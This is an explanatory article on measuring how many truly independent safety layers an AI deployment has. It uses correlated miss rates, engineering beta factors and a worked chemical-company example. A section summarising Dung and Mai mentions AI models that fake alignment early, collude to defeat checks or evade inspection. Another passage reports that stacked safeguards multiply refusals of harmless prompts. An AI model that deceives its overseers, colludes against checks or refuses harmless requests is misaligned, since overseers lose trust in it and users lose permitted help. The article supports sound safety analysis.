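# The effective number of independent safety layers in AI systems, and its use in risk registers

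## What a count of safety layers claims

The effective number of independent safety layers measures how much protection a group of safety controls gives, expressed as the number of fully independent controls that would protect equally well. Organisations that run AI systems commonly use several controls against one risk, such as a filter on user input, a second model that checks the first, and a person who approves the result. If those controls tend to fail on the same cases, four of them may protect no better than two independent ones. Most measurements of AI defences come from 2026 preprints, which were released before peer review, so they warrant some caution.

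### An entry in a risk register

A risk register is an organisation's running list of what could go wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, a register includes each risk's priority, owner and mitigation plan, and registers are fairly common in many industries, including cybersecurity. NIST, the United States' standards institute, gives its current guidance for cybersecurity in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025).

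Suppose that a company which sells laboratory chemicals uses a language model to draft replies to customers' emails. One entry in its register might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant sends a customer working instructions for making a toxic gas |
| Rating before controls | Likelihood medium, harm severe |
| Controls | Input filter; LLM judge; output filter; human review |
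| Rated effectiveness | Each control stops about 90% of harmful cases |
| Remaining risk | Very low |
| Owner | Head of product safety |

The input filter scans the customer's email for forbidden requests before the model reads it. The LLM judge, a second language model, reads the email and the draft reply and classifies the reply as safe or unsafe. The output filter scans the draft for dangerous content, and an employee reads any reply the other controls haven't blocked before it goes out. Each of these four controls is a layer, meaning it can stop a harmful input, output or action. Together they form a stack, which fails only if every layer fails on the same case. The nominal layer count, k, is the number of layers on the list, here four.

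Someone at the company moved this risk to "very low" because of four controls, which assumes that the controls fail independently. The entry doesn't state that assumption. The two filters may use the same list of terms. The judge and the drafting model may come from the same developer. The employee may see the judge's verdict before reading the draft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies automation bias, people's tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, as a limit on human oversight. An employee with that habit will pay the least attention to drafts the judge has passed, including those it passed wrongly.

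### Defence in depth

In engineering, defence in depth means using several layers against one risk. Nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity have long used the idea. In the Swiss cheese model, a common picture of it, each layer is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only where the holes in all the slices line up.

A near-disaster in 1961 shows both the value of the idea and its weak point. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) describes how a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the aircraft's break-up disabled two more, and the last, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion. A risk register would have listed four controls for the bomb, but a single crash removed three of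 them, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure.

Advice to layer AI safeguards is now widespread, and much of it calls for the layers to be independent. Ee and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told AI developers in 2023 to implement "multiple independent measures", citing the US nuclear regulator's definition, which also refers to independent layers. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* recommended using several safeguards in sequence because if one fails, the others may still succeed. The 2026 edition defines defence in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence". Its example of a technical stack is a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. The definition gives developers no test for whether such layers are independent, and independence is hard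 to judge in this example because several of the components may well be language models with similar training.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for AI systems that learn to predict their environment, warns that safeguards should rely on partly independent observations, models and authority rather than simply duplicate one another, so that one corrupted sensor or learned component cannot defeat them all. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, observe that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to defence in depth, and argue that its success depends on how far the layers share failure modes (the conditions under which they may fail).

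Stating the condition is not the same as checking it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) reviewed the literature on defending language models and found that authors who combine safeguards argue for independence on the basis of how different the mechanisms look. Some practical guidance explicitly recommends stacking defences on the ground that their mistakes are probably uncorrelated. More often, according to Alotaibi and Ahmed, operators leave the reasoning unstated and trust that if one detector misses something, another may catch it.

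### The multiplication argument

A miss is a harmful case that a layer fails to stop. The joint miss rate of a stack is the share of harmful cases that every layer misses. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful cases, and a miss by one doesn't change the probability that the other will miss too, the second layer misses 10% of the 10% that got past the first, so the joint miss rate is 1%. With four such layers it falls to 0.01%, or one harmful case in ten thousand, which is how the chemical company could arrive at "very low".

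Dung and Mai show how large a reduction in risk this argument can imply. A single safety technique that fails 1% of the time gives a 1% chance of failure. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing together if they are independent. If all ten instead fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of failure stays at 10%, and the organisation would have been safer with the single technique that fails 1% of the time. Both calculations for the ten techniques use the same individual failure rates, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how the failures are related.

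For two layers there is an exact formula that covers everything between those extremes. Write p₁ and p₂ for the miss rates of the two layers, and φ for their miss correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables ("did this layer miss this case?"). Then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) ).

The formula is exact. If a miss scores 1 and a catch scores 0, the joint miss rate is the average of the product of the two layers' scores. That average equals the product of the two miss rates plus the covariance of the scores. The covariance is the correlation φ times the two standard deviations, and the score of a layer with miss rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). When φ is zero, the covariance is zero and simply multiplying the miss rates is correct.

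With p₁ = p₂ = 0.1 and φ = 0.4, the product p₁p₂ is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%. That is more than four times what multiplication predicts. Other values of φ, for the same two layers and 1,000 harmful cases of which the first layer misses 100, give the following:

| φ | Joint miss rate | Of the 100 cases the first layer misses, the second catches |
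|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 |

A correlated second layer therefore still helps. At φ = 0.4 it cuts the harmful cases that get through from 100 to 46, but a reader of the register would expect a cut to 10. Alotaibi and Ahmed say more generally that a second layer reduces the joint miss rate whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through, and that correlation shrinks the gain without removing it.

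A φ of 0.4 is a realistic figure for some AI layers. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran several LLM judges over 560 proposed actions of AI agents, all of which the judges should have blocked. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions should have missed 1.1% together under multiplication. They missed 5.2% together, or 29 actions, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.43. (Yang counted a referral to a human as a catch here.)

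Correlation matters more as the layers improve. If two layers each miss only 1% of harmful cases, multiplication gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%, but with φ still at 0.4 the formula gives about 0.41%, roughly forty times as much. If an organisation improves each layer separately but leaves whatever they share untouched, its actual joint miss rate will be a growing multiple of the rate it calculates by multiplication.

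When two layers' miss rates differ, φ cannot reach 1. If one layer misses 10% and the other misses 30%, the largest possible φ is about 0.51. At that value, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so the joint miss rate is 10%, the same as the stronger layer's own rate, and the weaker layer adds nothing. Because a modest φ can mean complete overlap, it is unsafe to compare φ across pairs without also looking at the miss rates.

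For stacks of more than two layers, even a complete set of pairwise correlations does not determine the joint miss rate, because the same correlations are compatible with different rates of three or four layers missing together. If the chemical company knows only that each of its four layers misses 10% of harmful cases, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Multiplying the four miss rates gives 0.01%, which is near the favourable end of that range.

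### False alarms add up

Layers also block harmless cases by mistake. A harmful email gets through only if all four layers miss it, but a harmless one goes unanswered if any one layer blocks it. Adding a layer can therefore reduce the share of harmful cases that get through, but it can also increase the share of harmless ones that the stack blocks.

Correlation has the opposite effect on false alarms. Suppose two layers each block 10% of harmless emails. If their false alarms are independent, the pair blocks 19%. If the correlation is 0.4, more of the false alarms overlap and the pair blocks 15.4%. Adding a near-copy of a filter therefore gives little extra protection and few extra false alarms, while adding a very different filter gives more of both. A single "effectiveness" rating in a register cannot show both effects, because misses occur among harmful cases and false alarms among harmless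 ones. Yang therefore counted false alarms on a separate set of 379 actions that the layers should have allowed.

Combining safeguards can greatly increase refusals of harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on an open language model with 100 harmless prompts. The bare model refused 8% of them, and with one safeguard added it refused between 8% and 39%. Sixty of the prompts were refused in at least one of these single-safeguard tests. With all seven safeguards in place, the system refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Some of the safeguards do more than block, which partly explains the extra refusals. One adds a system prompt that primes the model to refuse, and another queries the model several times on scrambled copies of the prompt and takes a vote. The two-layer formula assumes that both layers judge the same input, but in a working system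 one layer can change what the next one receives.

### An effective number, and three ways to judge it

The shorthand k_eff, for the effective number of layers, has no agreed definition in research on AI safeguards. It refers to a family of measures that can give different values for the same stack. Yang's version, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers or n_mult, converts an observed joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers. For example, two layers with 10% miss rates and a φ of 0.4 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. He reports finding no earlier use of the construction for joint failures in reliability engineering or in sampling statistics, and offers to align with a standard definition if one exists.

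Studies of judge panels, in which several language models assess the same answer, use a related quantity called n_eff. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges is equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes on three datasets, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that 16 judges are equivalent to about 4.7. Shared errors are the underlying problem for both judge panels and safety stacks, but an operator cannot use these figures in a risk register because they count votes towards a shared verdict, whereas any single layer in a stack can block.

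Researchers differ on how an organisation should assess how much protection its own stack of safety layers gives. One view is that it should judge independence from the design, by tracing what the layers have in common. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) supports this with evidence from protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, arguing that even a small common cause can dominate the joint failure of otherwise reliable barriers. Yang instead computes an effective number from the cases that the layers miss together. Alotaibi and Ahmed hold that operators face attacks on the assembled system, and that measuring its layers separately or in pairs does not predict how often such attacks succeed.

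## Judging independence from the design

One reason to judge independence from the design is that serious joint failures are rarely observed. If the chemical company's four layers were independent, it would expect all four to miss only about one harmful email in ten thousand. The company may never receive that many harmful emails, so having no joint misses on record would be very weak evidence of independence. But it can check today whether its two filters use the same list of terms.

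Industries with far better records have the same difficulty. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations to find out how often safety equipment fails together. The equipment included about 14,000 valves, dampers, detectors and transmitters. They counted 795 dangerous failures that automatic monitoring had not revealed, and 211 of those were part of common-cause events. For blowdown valves the number was only 17. They warn that even rates pooled over several installations remain highly uncertain. The nuclear industry has pooled its records of common-cause events internationally since the 1990s.

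A design review can also uncover a cause that has not yet produced a joint failure. Hauge and colleagues explain joint failures using two concepts from nuclear engineering. A root cause is the basic reason a component fails, such as extra sand in a pipe. A coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to the same cause, such as two similar valves in the same stretch of pipe. It does not cause a failure by itself, but it allows one failure to repeat across the group. When a single component had failed through a mistake in design, installation or maintenance, the reviewers asked whether the same mistake could have disabled others soon afterwards. If so, they recorded a potential common-cause failure. These cases could not carry the same weight as actual joint failures in an estimate, but they pointed to weaknesses that an operator who counts only joint failures would miss.

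In a stack of AI layers, an unusual wording that disguises a dangerous request would be a root cause, and a model that two layers share would be a coupling factor. The operator can list what its layers share, even though it cannot list every wording that attackers will try.

### The admission test in layer-of-protection analysis

Chemical and oil companies make this judgement formally, using layer-of-protection analysis. For each accident scenario, engineers estimate how often the initiating event, the fault that starts it, occurs. They multiply that frequency by the failure probability of each layer between the fault and the accident. Because they multiply, they may count only safeguards that qualify as an "independent protection layer", a requirement that Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, describes as a key assumption of the method.

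*Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, an American Institute of Chemical Engineers conference paper, gives three criteria for an independent protection layer (IPL): effectiveness, independence and auditability. An effective layer prevents the accident when it works as designed. According to The Petro Solutions' *Rules for Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, an independent layer does not depend on the initiating event or on the components of any other layer already credited in the same scenario. Auditability means that someone can check the claimed failure probability. According to the conference paper, companies frequently leave auditability until someone has to carry out the audit.

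Independence from the initiating event is easy to overlook. GE Vernova's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a software manual, gives the example of a controller that monitors the liquid level in a high-pressure vessel. If the level falls too low, the controller closes a valve to keep pressure from escaping and rupturing equipment downstream. An alarm for low liquid level counts as an independent layer because it has its own hardware and its own connections to the vessel, so it keeps working if the controller fails. If the alarm instead took its reading from the controller's sensor, a stuck sensor would both start the incident and keep the alarm from sounding, and the alarm would not count as an independent layer. The International Electrotechnical Commission's guidelines for the process industry (IEC, 2003) also illustrate the independence of a control function from the initiating cause.

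Engineers usually credit a layer that passes the test with cutting the estimated accident frequency by a power of ten. They typically assume that an ordinary control loop, or an operator's response to an alarm, fails one time in ten, which cuts the estimate tenfold. Automatic shutdown systems built to stricter standards can cut it by a factor of a hundred or more. If the initiating event happens once in ten years, two layers that each cut the estimate tenfold bring it down to one accident in a thousand years. If both layers depend on the same sensor, the engineers credit only one of them, and the estimate is one accident in a hundred years. Two alarms that rely on the same operator also count as one layer, because an operator who is absent or overwhelmed will answer neither.

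The test is deliberately cautious. A second layer that shares the first layer's sensor but has its own valve gets no credit, even though it would still help if the first valve stuck. Engineers who want to count that partial help can model the shared sensor separately in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that lead to an accident.

Primatech also points out that mistakes in qualifying safeguards are common, and that a safeguard can qualify in one scenario but not in another. An organisation therefore needs to judge a control's independence separately for each risk in its register.

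### Setting a beta factor from a checklist

Functional safety engineers, who design automatic protection systems, allow for partial dependence with a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables the other redundant components. If a sensor fails on 1% of demands and β is 10%, the shared cause alone disables a pair of such sensors on 0.1% of demands, ten times the 0.01% expected if the sensors failed independently.

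Engineers can set β from a checklist in part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The 2010 edition has 37 questions, by the count of Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*. The questions fall into eight groups:

- physical separation
- diversity and redundancy
- complexity and maturity of the design
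- analysis of past failures
- procedures
- competence and training
- control of the environment
- environmental testing

An earlier draft of the standard, IEC (1997), contains a complete set of scores. Each "yes" earns points, and the total is the score S. For sensors and actuators (the devices that carry out a safety action, such as valves), some of the points are:

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
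| Signal cables for each channel run separately everywhere | 3 |
| Sensors work on different physical principles, such as pressure and temperature | 7.5 |
| Different people maintain each channel at different times | 2.5 |
| Designers have had training in common-cause failures | 5 |
| The system has passed tests for heat, vibration, interference and similar influences | 20 |

A channel here is one of the redundant copies. The engineer then converts the score into β:

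| Total points | β, sensors and actuators | β, logic systems |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 10% | 5% |
| From 45 up to 70 | 5% | 2% |
| From 70 up to 120 | 2% | 1% |
| At least 120 | 1% | 0.5% |

Automatic self-tests can improve the result, because many shared causes disable the channels one after another, and a frequent test may reveal the first failure in time to shut the plant down safely. The draft therefore splits the points into X, for measures that self-tests make more effective, and Y, for the rest. The score S is X + Y for failures that self-tests cannot detect and X(Z + 1) + Y for those they can, where Z runs from 0 to 2 according to how thorough and frequent the tests are. In one of the draft's examples, a logic system with diverse channels has X = 33.5 and Y = 25.5. Its score is 59, which gives a β of 2%. For failures that the best self-tests can detect, Z is 2, so the score rises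 to 126 and β falls to 0.5%.

These numbers have little data behind them, despite their apparent precision. The IEC draft acknowledges that no data on hardware-related common-cause failures were available to calibrate the method, and that its tables rest on engineering judgement. Govardhan Rao and colleagues find no explanation in the 2010 edition of how the points for each question were chosen.

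The maintenance records from the oil and gas installations provide a check on the usual range. Hauge and colleagues suggest β values of 11% to 20% for the seven equipment groups they studied, two to four times the 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 handbook. All seven values are above the checklist's maximum of 10%. Their figures are also rough. The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in a group, but real events often disable only some, so estimating β from the records takes some compromise. Results also varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause events for some types of equipment. Still, all seven values are higher than the handbook's, and Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic.

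### Overlap among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai bring this way of thinking to AI, with written arguments in place of scores. Their paper came out as a preprint in October 2025 and in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference in July 2026. It covers seven techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** Developers train a model towards outputs that human raters prefer.
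- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).** An AI evaluator supplies the ratings, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation.** A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
- **AI debate.** Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner.
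- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them.
- **Scientist AI.** This proposed system would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification.** A person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, trains the AIs on the combined result, and repeats the process.

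Most of these techniques shape a model during training, so they are not layers that could block a particular email, but the problem of overlap is the same. Dung and Mai left monitoring and safety evaluations out of the comparison, though they regard both as promising parts of a wider defence.

They then asked whether each technique is prone to seven general failure modes. One is a high "safety tax", meaning extra expense or lost performance that developers may be unwilling or unable to accept. Another is an extreme or sudden jump in AI capabilities. The third is early deception, in which a model begins pretending to be aligned early in its development, and the fourth is collusion, in which AI systems cooperate to defeat a check. The fifth is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for example on insecure code, leads to broad bad behaviour. The last two are that judging how well a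 task was done may be no easier than doing it, and that a model may generalise dangerously, behaving well in training and badly elsewhere. The table below gives their verdicts, with "yes" where a technique is prone to the failure mode.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
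| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

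Dung and Mai reached each judgment by reasoning from how the technique works and from earlier research, without running experiments or counting joint failures. For instance, RLAIF is vulnerable to collusion because the model in training and its evaluator are both AI systems and might cooperate, while RLHF is not, because all its feedback comes from people. Representation engineering is applied after a model has acquired its capabilities, so a model that has already learned to deceive might evade it.

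RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai trace this to a common training process, in which developers train a model on a very large body of text and then adjust it with examples and feedback. These three techniques are also the cheap ones. Dung and Mai therefore conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk.

Debate and representation engineering, by contrast, share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. They might cover almost every failure mode between them if developers can make them work together, and Dung and Mai want much more research on fitting debate into ordinary training. They also regard Scientist AI and iterated amplification as promising because they have few failure modes, though both carry a high safety tax that publicly funded projects may be better placed to bear. Dangerous generalisation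 affects six of the seven techniques, which makes it a priority for research. More generally, Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the others over a more reliable one that fails alongside them.

They call the analysis exploratory, and parts of it are unreliable. Their table lists iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. Their later discussion supports the text, since it names only debate and Scientist AI as free of the deception problem. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, which is more than representation engineering has, and it is no longer among the techniques with the fewest. The overlap among the three cheap techniques doesn't depend on the disputed table entries.

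### A dependency table for four layers

The chemical company needs to compare the particular layers it runs, and it can use a dependency table with one row for each layer and one column for each thing that layers might share. Suppose the company looks up the facts and fills in the table below. The drafting model is not a layer, but it has a row because the accident begins with a dangerous draft.

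| | Base model | Training data | Vendor | Text it reads | Hosting | Responsible team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting model | Model A | Developer A's data | Developer A | Customer's email | Developer A's cloud | Product |
| Input filter | None | Term list T | In-house | Customer's email | Company mail server | Security |
| LLM judge | Model A | Developer A's data | Developer A | Email and draft | Developer A's cloud | Product |
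| Output filter | None | Term list T | In-house | Draft | Company mail server | Security |
| Human review | None | Staff safety course | In-house | Draft and judge's verdict | Company mail server | Customer support |

The company looks for repeated entries in each column. For each repeated entry, it asks what single event could make all the layers that share it miss the same harmful email.

Both filters are rule layers, which match fixed patterns in text and use no model output, and both use term list T. If a customer asks for the gas by an obscure trade name that isn't on the list, the input filter misses the request, and if the draft repeats the name, the output filter misses the draft. The security team maintains both filters, and one mistaken edit to the list affects both. The output filter can still catch some cases that the input filter misses, because a draft may contain a listed term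 that the email avoided. But because the filters share a component, they get one credit between them under the admission test of layer-of-protection analysis.

The judge and the drafting model both run on model A. An email that leads model A to treat a dangerous request as routine laboratory work during drafting may mislead it again when it judges the draft. The judge is therefore not independent of the initiating event and is not credited as an independent layer.

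Human review looks separate in most columns, but the employee sees the judge's verdict and may repeat its mistake because of automation bias. Hauge and colleagues call this kind of chain a cascading failure, in which one component's failure changes the conditions under which the next one works. They note that common-cause calculations traditionally leave such failures out, so a company that used only a β checklist could overlook this dependency. A strict analyst would refuse credit for the human review too, because the employee's attention depends on model A.

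Both filters run on the mail server, so if it restarts with filtering switched off, both stop working at once, whatever their term lists contain. Hauge and colleagues describe a similar case from an installation where several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. The valves drew hydraulic power from the same unit, which probably had air in its lines after an overhaul. They write that engineers would ideally model such a unit as a separate source of failure. The company could likewise give the mail server its own entry in the register.

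On this strict reading, the company can count only one of the four layers it listed. If that layer stops 90% of harmful cases, 10% get through, not the 0.01% the company calculated by multiplying four miss rates. The company could count human review as a second layer if it hid the judge's verdict until the employee had recorded a decision, which would bring the figure to 1%. Using another developer's model as the judge would remove the repeated entries for base model and vendor, but the layers might still miss the same cases, since different developers may train on much the same text.

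### Limits of design judgements

Much of this depends on the assessor. Govardhan Rao and colleagues describe a method in which the assessor first sets the highest possible β at 10% if the company's safety culture is strong, 20% if it is moderate and 30% if it is poor. Two assessors could agree on every technical answer and still arrive at values that differ by a factor of three. The scores for individual items are also open to dispute. In the 1997 draft, training the designers of a logic system in common-cause failures earns five points, while having different designers work on each channel without communicating earns two.

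The company should keep facts separate from the weights it gives them. A second person can check which model the judge runs on and whether the employee sees its verdict. The weight to give each fact is a matter of opinion, so the company should record the reason for it. Dung and Mai gave their reasons cell by cell, which lets a reader find the conflict over iterated amplification.

A more serious weakness is that a dependency table does not show how much each shared item contributes to joint misses. A shared base model could account for nearly all of two layers' misses or for very few of them. Counting the shared entries doesn't help, because one common term list may matter more than a common vendor, host and team combined. Dung and Mai's table has the same limitation, since six shared failure modes that seldom occur could matter less than one that occurs constantly. β checklists do assign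 numbers to shared items, but coarsely. Hauge and colleagues observe that an engineer usually has to improve the answers to several questions before β changes, so better separation of two components may not affect it.

Defenders of the design view can accept this and still find the table useful. It gives an operator with no joint-failure data a cautious figure, such as the 10% above, and it shows which pairs of layers to test first. It cannot give a best estimate, and an operator who treated the cautious figure as one would undervalue layers that overlap only partly and might remove a filter that was stopping many harmful emails.

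The checklists were also written for hardware. IEC (2010) describes the β method in IEC 61508 as one for hardware-related common-cause failures, and its questions about cables, cabinets and voltage have no obvious counterpart in a language model. Some of the reasoning behind the scores does not transfer either. Self-tests justify a lower β because hardware channels often fail at different moments, but layers that miss the same email all do so within minutes, which leaves no time to detect the first failure. An attacker can also search for wordings that a language model misses, whereas hardware wears out without anyone trying to break it. Finally, the checklists give points for using different manufacturers on the assumption that they make different mistakes, but Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with independently written programs cast doubt on that assumption for software.

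The procedure does carry over. Engineers list the coupling factors, ask what root cause could act through each, and then remove either the cause or the coupling factor. They already adapt this procedure to new equipment. Hauge and colleagues wrote separate checklists for different kinds of valves and detectors, and Govardhan Rao and colleagues added 33 questions to the standard list, including whether different channels run separately developed software. An AI checklist could ask about base models, training data and verdicts instead of cables, but there would be no basis for copying the old points.

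They would also need to account for the drawbacks of diversity. Hauge and colleagues warn that the more kinds of device a plant has, the less familiar its technicians become with each one, which can introduce human errors. A company that bought each of its four layers from a different vendor would have four systems to update and understand, and a small team might misconfigure one.

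## Computing an effective number from joint failures

The dependency table shows that the chemical company's judge and drafting model share a base model, but not how many harmful emails get through as a result. To find out, the company would have to test every layer on the same set of harmful emails and count the ones that all of them miss. Suppose it tries 1,000 emails. Each of the four layers misses 100, and 12 get past all four.

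That is a joint miss rate of 1.2%, which may look respectable on its own. The head of product safety can't tell from it that four independent layers of the same accuracy would have missed only 0.01%. The correlations between pairs of layers would hint at the gap, but a φ of 0.4 is abstract, and its consequences depend on the layers' miss rates. An effective number expresses the finding in layers, a unit the register already uses. The entry lists four layers, but in the test they protected about as well as 1.9 independent ones.

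### From a joint miss rate to a number of layers

Yang's measure, n_mult, is the number of independent and equally accurate layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate. Write P for the joint miss rate and g for the miss rate of a typical layer in the stack. If n layers are independent and each misses a fraction g of harmful cases, the fraction that all of them miss is gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to P and taking logarithms gives

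n_mult = ln P / ln g.

For the company, P is 0.012 and g is 0.1, so n_mult is ln 0.012 / ln 0.1, or 1.92.

Logarithms to any base give the same result, but base ten makes the result easier to picture. A layer that misses 10% of harmful cases cuts their number by one power of ten, so four such layers would cut it by four powers of ten if they were independent. The company's stack cuts it by 1.92 powers of ten. Layer-of-protection analysis also credits layers in powers of ten, but engineers decide that credit from the design, while n_mult is calculated from counted misses.

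Layers usually differ in accuracy, and Yang takes g to be the geometric mean of their miss rates. For k layers with miss rates p₁ to pₖ,

g = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k).

With this choice, a stack of k independent layers has an n_mult of exactly k, because its joint miss rate is the product of the individual rates, which equals gᵏ. This isn't generally true of the ordinary average. For example, two independent layers that miss 50% and 1% of cases have a joint miss rate of 0.5%. Their ordinary average is 25.5%, which would give an n_mult of 3.9. Their geometric mean is about 7.1%, which gives the correct value of 2.

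Reliability engineers make a similar choice. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand and Lundteigen use the geometric mean as a representative failure rate for non-identical redundant components. They warn that the result may be unrealistic unless the rates are of the same order of magnitude, and the same caution applies to n_mult.

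n_mult can exceed k. If two layers each miss 10% of cases but only 0.5% get past both, n_mult is 2.3, because each layer tends to catch what the other misses. If no case gets past the whole stack during the test, P is zero and the formula has no finite value, so the company could state only a lower bound on n_mult.

### The floor

A stack never misses more cases than its most accurate layer does, since a case has to get past that layer too. P is therefore at most the smallest of the miss rates, p_min, and it follows that

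n_mult ≥ ln p_min / ln g.

Yang calls the right-hand side the floor. A stack is at its floor when every case that the most accurate layer misses also gets past all the others, so the other layers add nothing. The floor is 1 when all the miss rates are equal, because p_min then equals g, and higher than 1 when they differ.

n_mult can be well above 1 even when one layer adds no protection. Suppose two layers miss 50% and 1% of harmful cases, and the weaker one misses everything the stronger one misses. The joint miss rate is 1%, so the company could switch off the weaker layer and lose no protection. But n_mult is ln 0.01 / ln 0.0707, or 1.74, where 0.0707 is the geometric mean of the two miss rates. A reader who expected a redundant layer to give a value of 1 would conclude that the weaker layer was worth about three quarters of an independent one. For this pair, n_mult ranges from 1.74 at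 complete overlap to 2 at independence.

Yang reports the floor beside every value of n_mult for this reason, and where a comparison matters he also gives a normalised reading:

normalised reading = (n_mult − floor) / (k − floor).

It is 0 when the misses overlap completely and 1 when the layers are independent. Substituting the definitions and cancelling ln g leaves a simpler form:

normalised reading = ln(P / p_min) / ln(product of the other layers' miss rates).

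The numerator is the reduction, on a logarithmic scale, that the other layers achieve beyond the most accurate one. The denominator is the reduction they would achieve if all the layers were independent.

The two stacks below have the same n_mult, but the second one gets more of its protection from a single layer.

| | Four equal layers | Four unequal layers |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 20%, 10%, 10%, 5% |
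| Geometric mean, g | 10% | 10% |
| Joint miss rate | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| n_mult | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Floor | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Normalised reading | 0.31 | 0.23 |

In the first stack, any one layer alone would let 100 of 1,000 harmful emails through, and adding the other three reduces that to 12. In the second, the best layer alone would let 50 through, so the other three add less protection. A register that recorded only "1.9" would not show this difference.

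Normalising doesn't make a comparison reliable when one layer of a pair is very weak, because the floor approaches 2 and leaves almost no range between them. Yang tested a list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. When he paired it with each of his LLM judges, the floor was between 1.83 and 1.88, so he declined to interpret the pairs' values of 1.91 to 1.97.

### Effective counts in ecology and elsewhere

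Yang claims no new mathematics for n_mult. He borrows the construction from ecology, where researchers describe a community by the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. If 80% of the trees in a wood are oaks and the rest are split evenly between ash and birch, the wood has three species, but a walker sees mostly oaks. Ecologists use a family of formulas called Hill numbers to express this. As *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) sets out, the Hill number of order q for species with shares p₁ to p_S is

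D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + p_S^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The formula is undefined at q = 1, so ecologists use its limit there, the exponential of Shannon entropy (a measure of how hard it is to predict the species of a randomly chosen tree).

The order q sets how much the rare species count. For the wood, order 0 gives 3, the number of species. Order 1 gives about 1.9, and order 2 gives about 1.5. According to *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of these measures, infinite order ignores rare species. It gives 1.25 here, which is 1 divided by the oaks' share. So even in the field Yang borrowed from, the same wood has several effective numbers of species, and an ecologist has to say which order a figure uses.

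*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), which extends these measures to species that resemble one another, lists properties that an effective number should have. A population of N equally common and completely different species should score N, and one whose species are all identical should score 1. Merging two identical species should not change the score.

n_mult has the first property, since independent layers always score k. It has the second only when the miss rates are equal, because otherwise the floor is above 1. It lacks the third, which can produce odd results in a register. Suppose a stack has two independent layers with miss rates of 10% and 1%, so its joint miss rate is 0.1% and its n_mult is 2. If the company adds an exact copy of the weaker layer, the joint miss rate stays at 0.1% because the copy catches nothing new, but n_mult rises to 2.25 because the extra 10% raises the geometric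 mean. An exact copy of the stronger layer would instead lower n_mult to 1.8. A company should therefore be wary of comparing n_mult before and after it adds a layer. The joint miss rate shows directly whether the addition helped.

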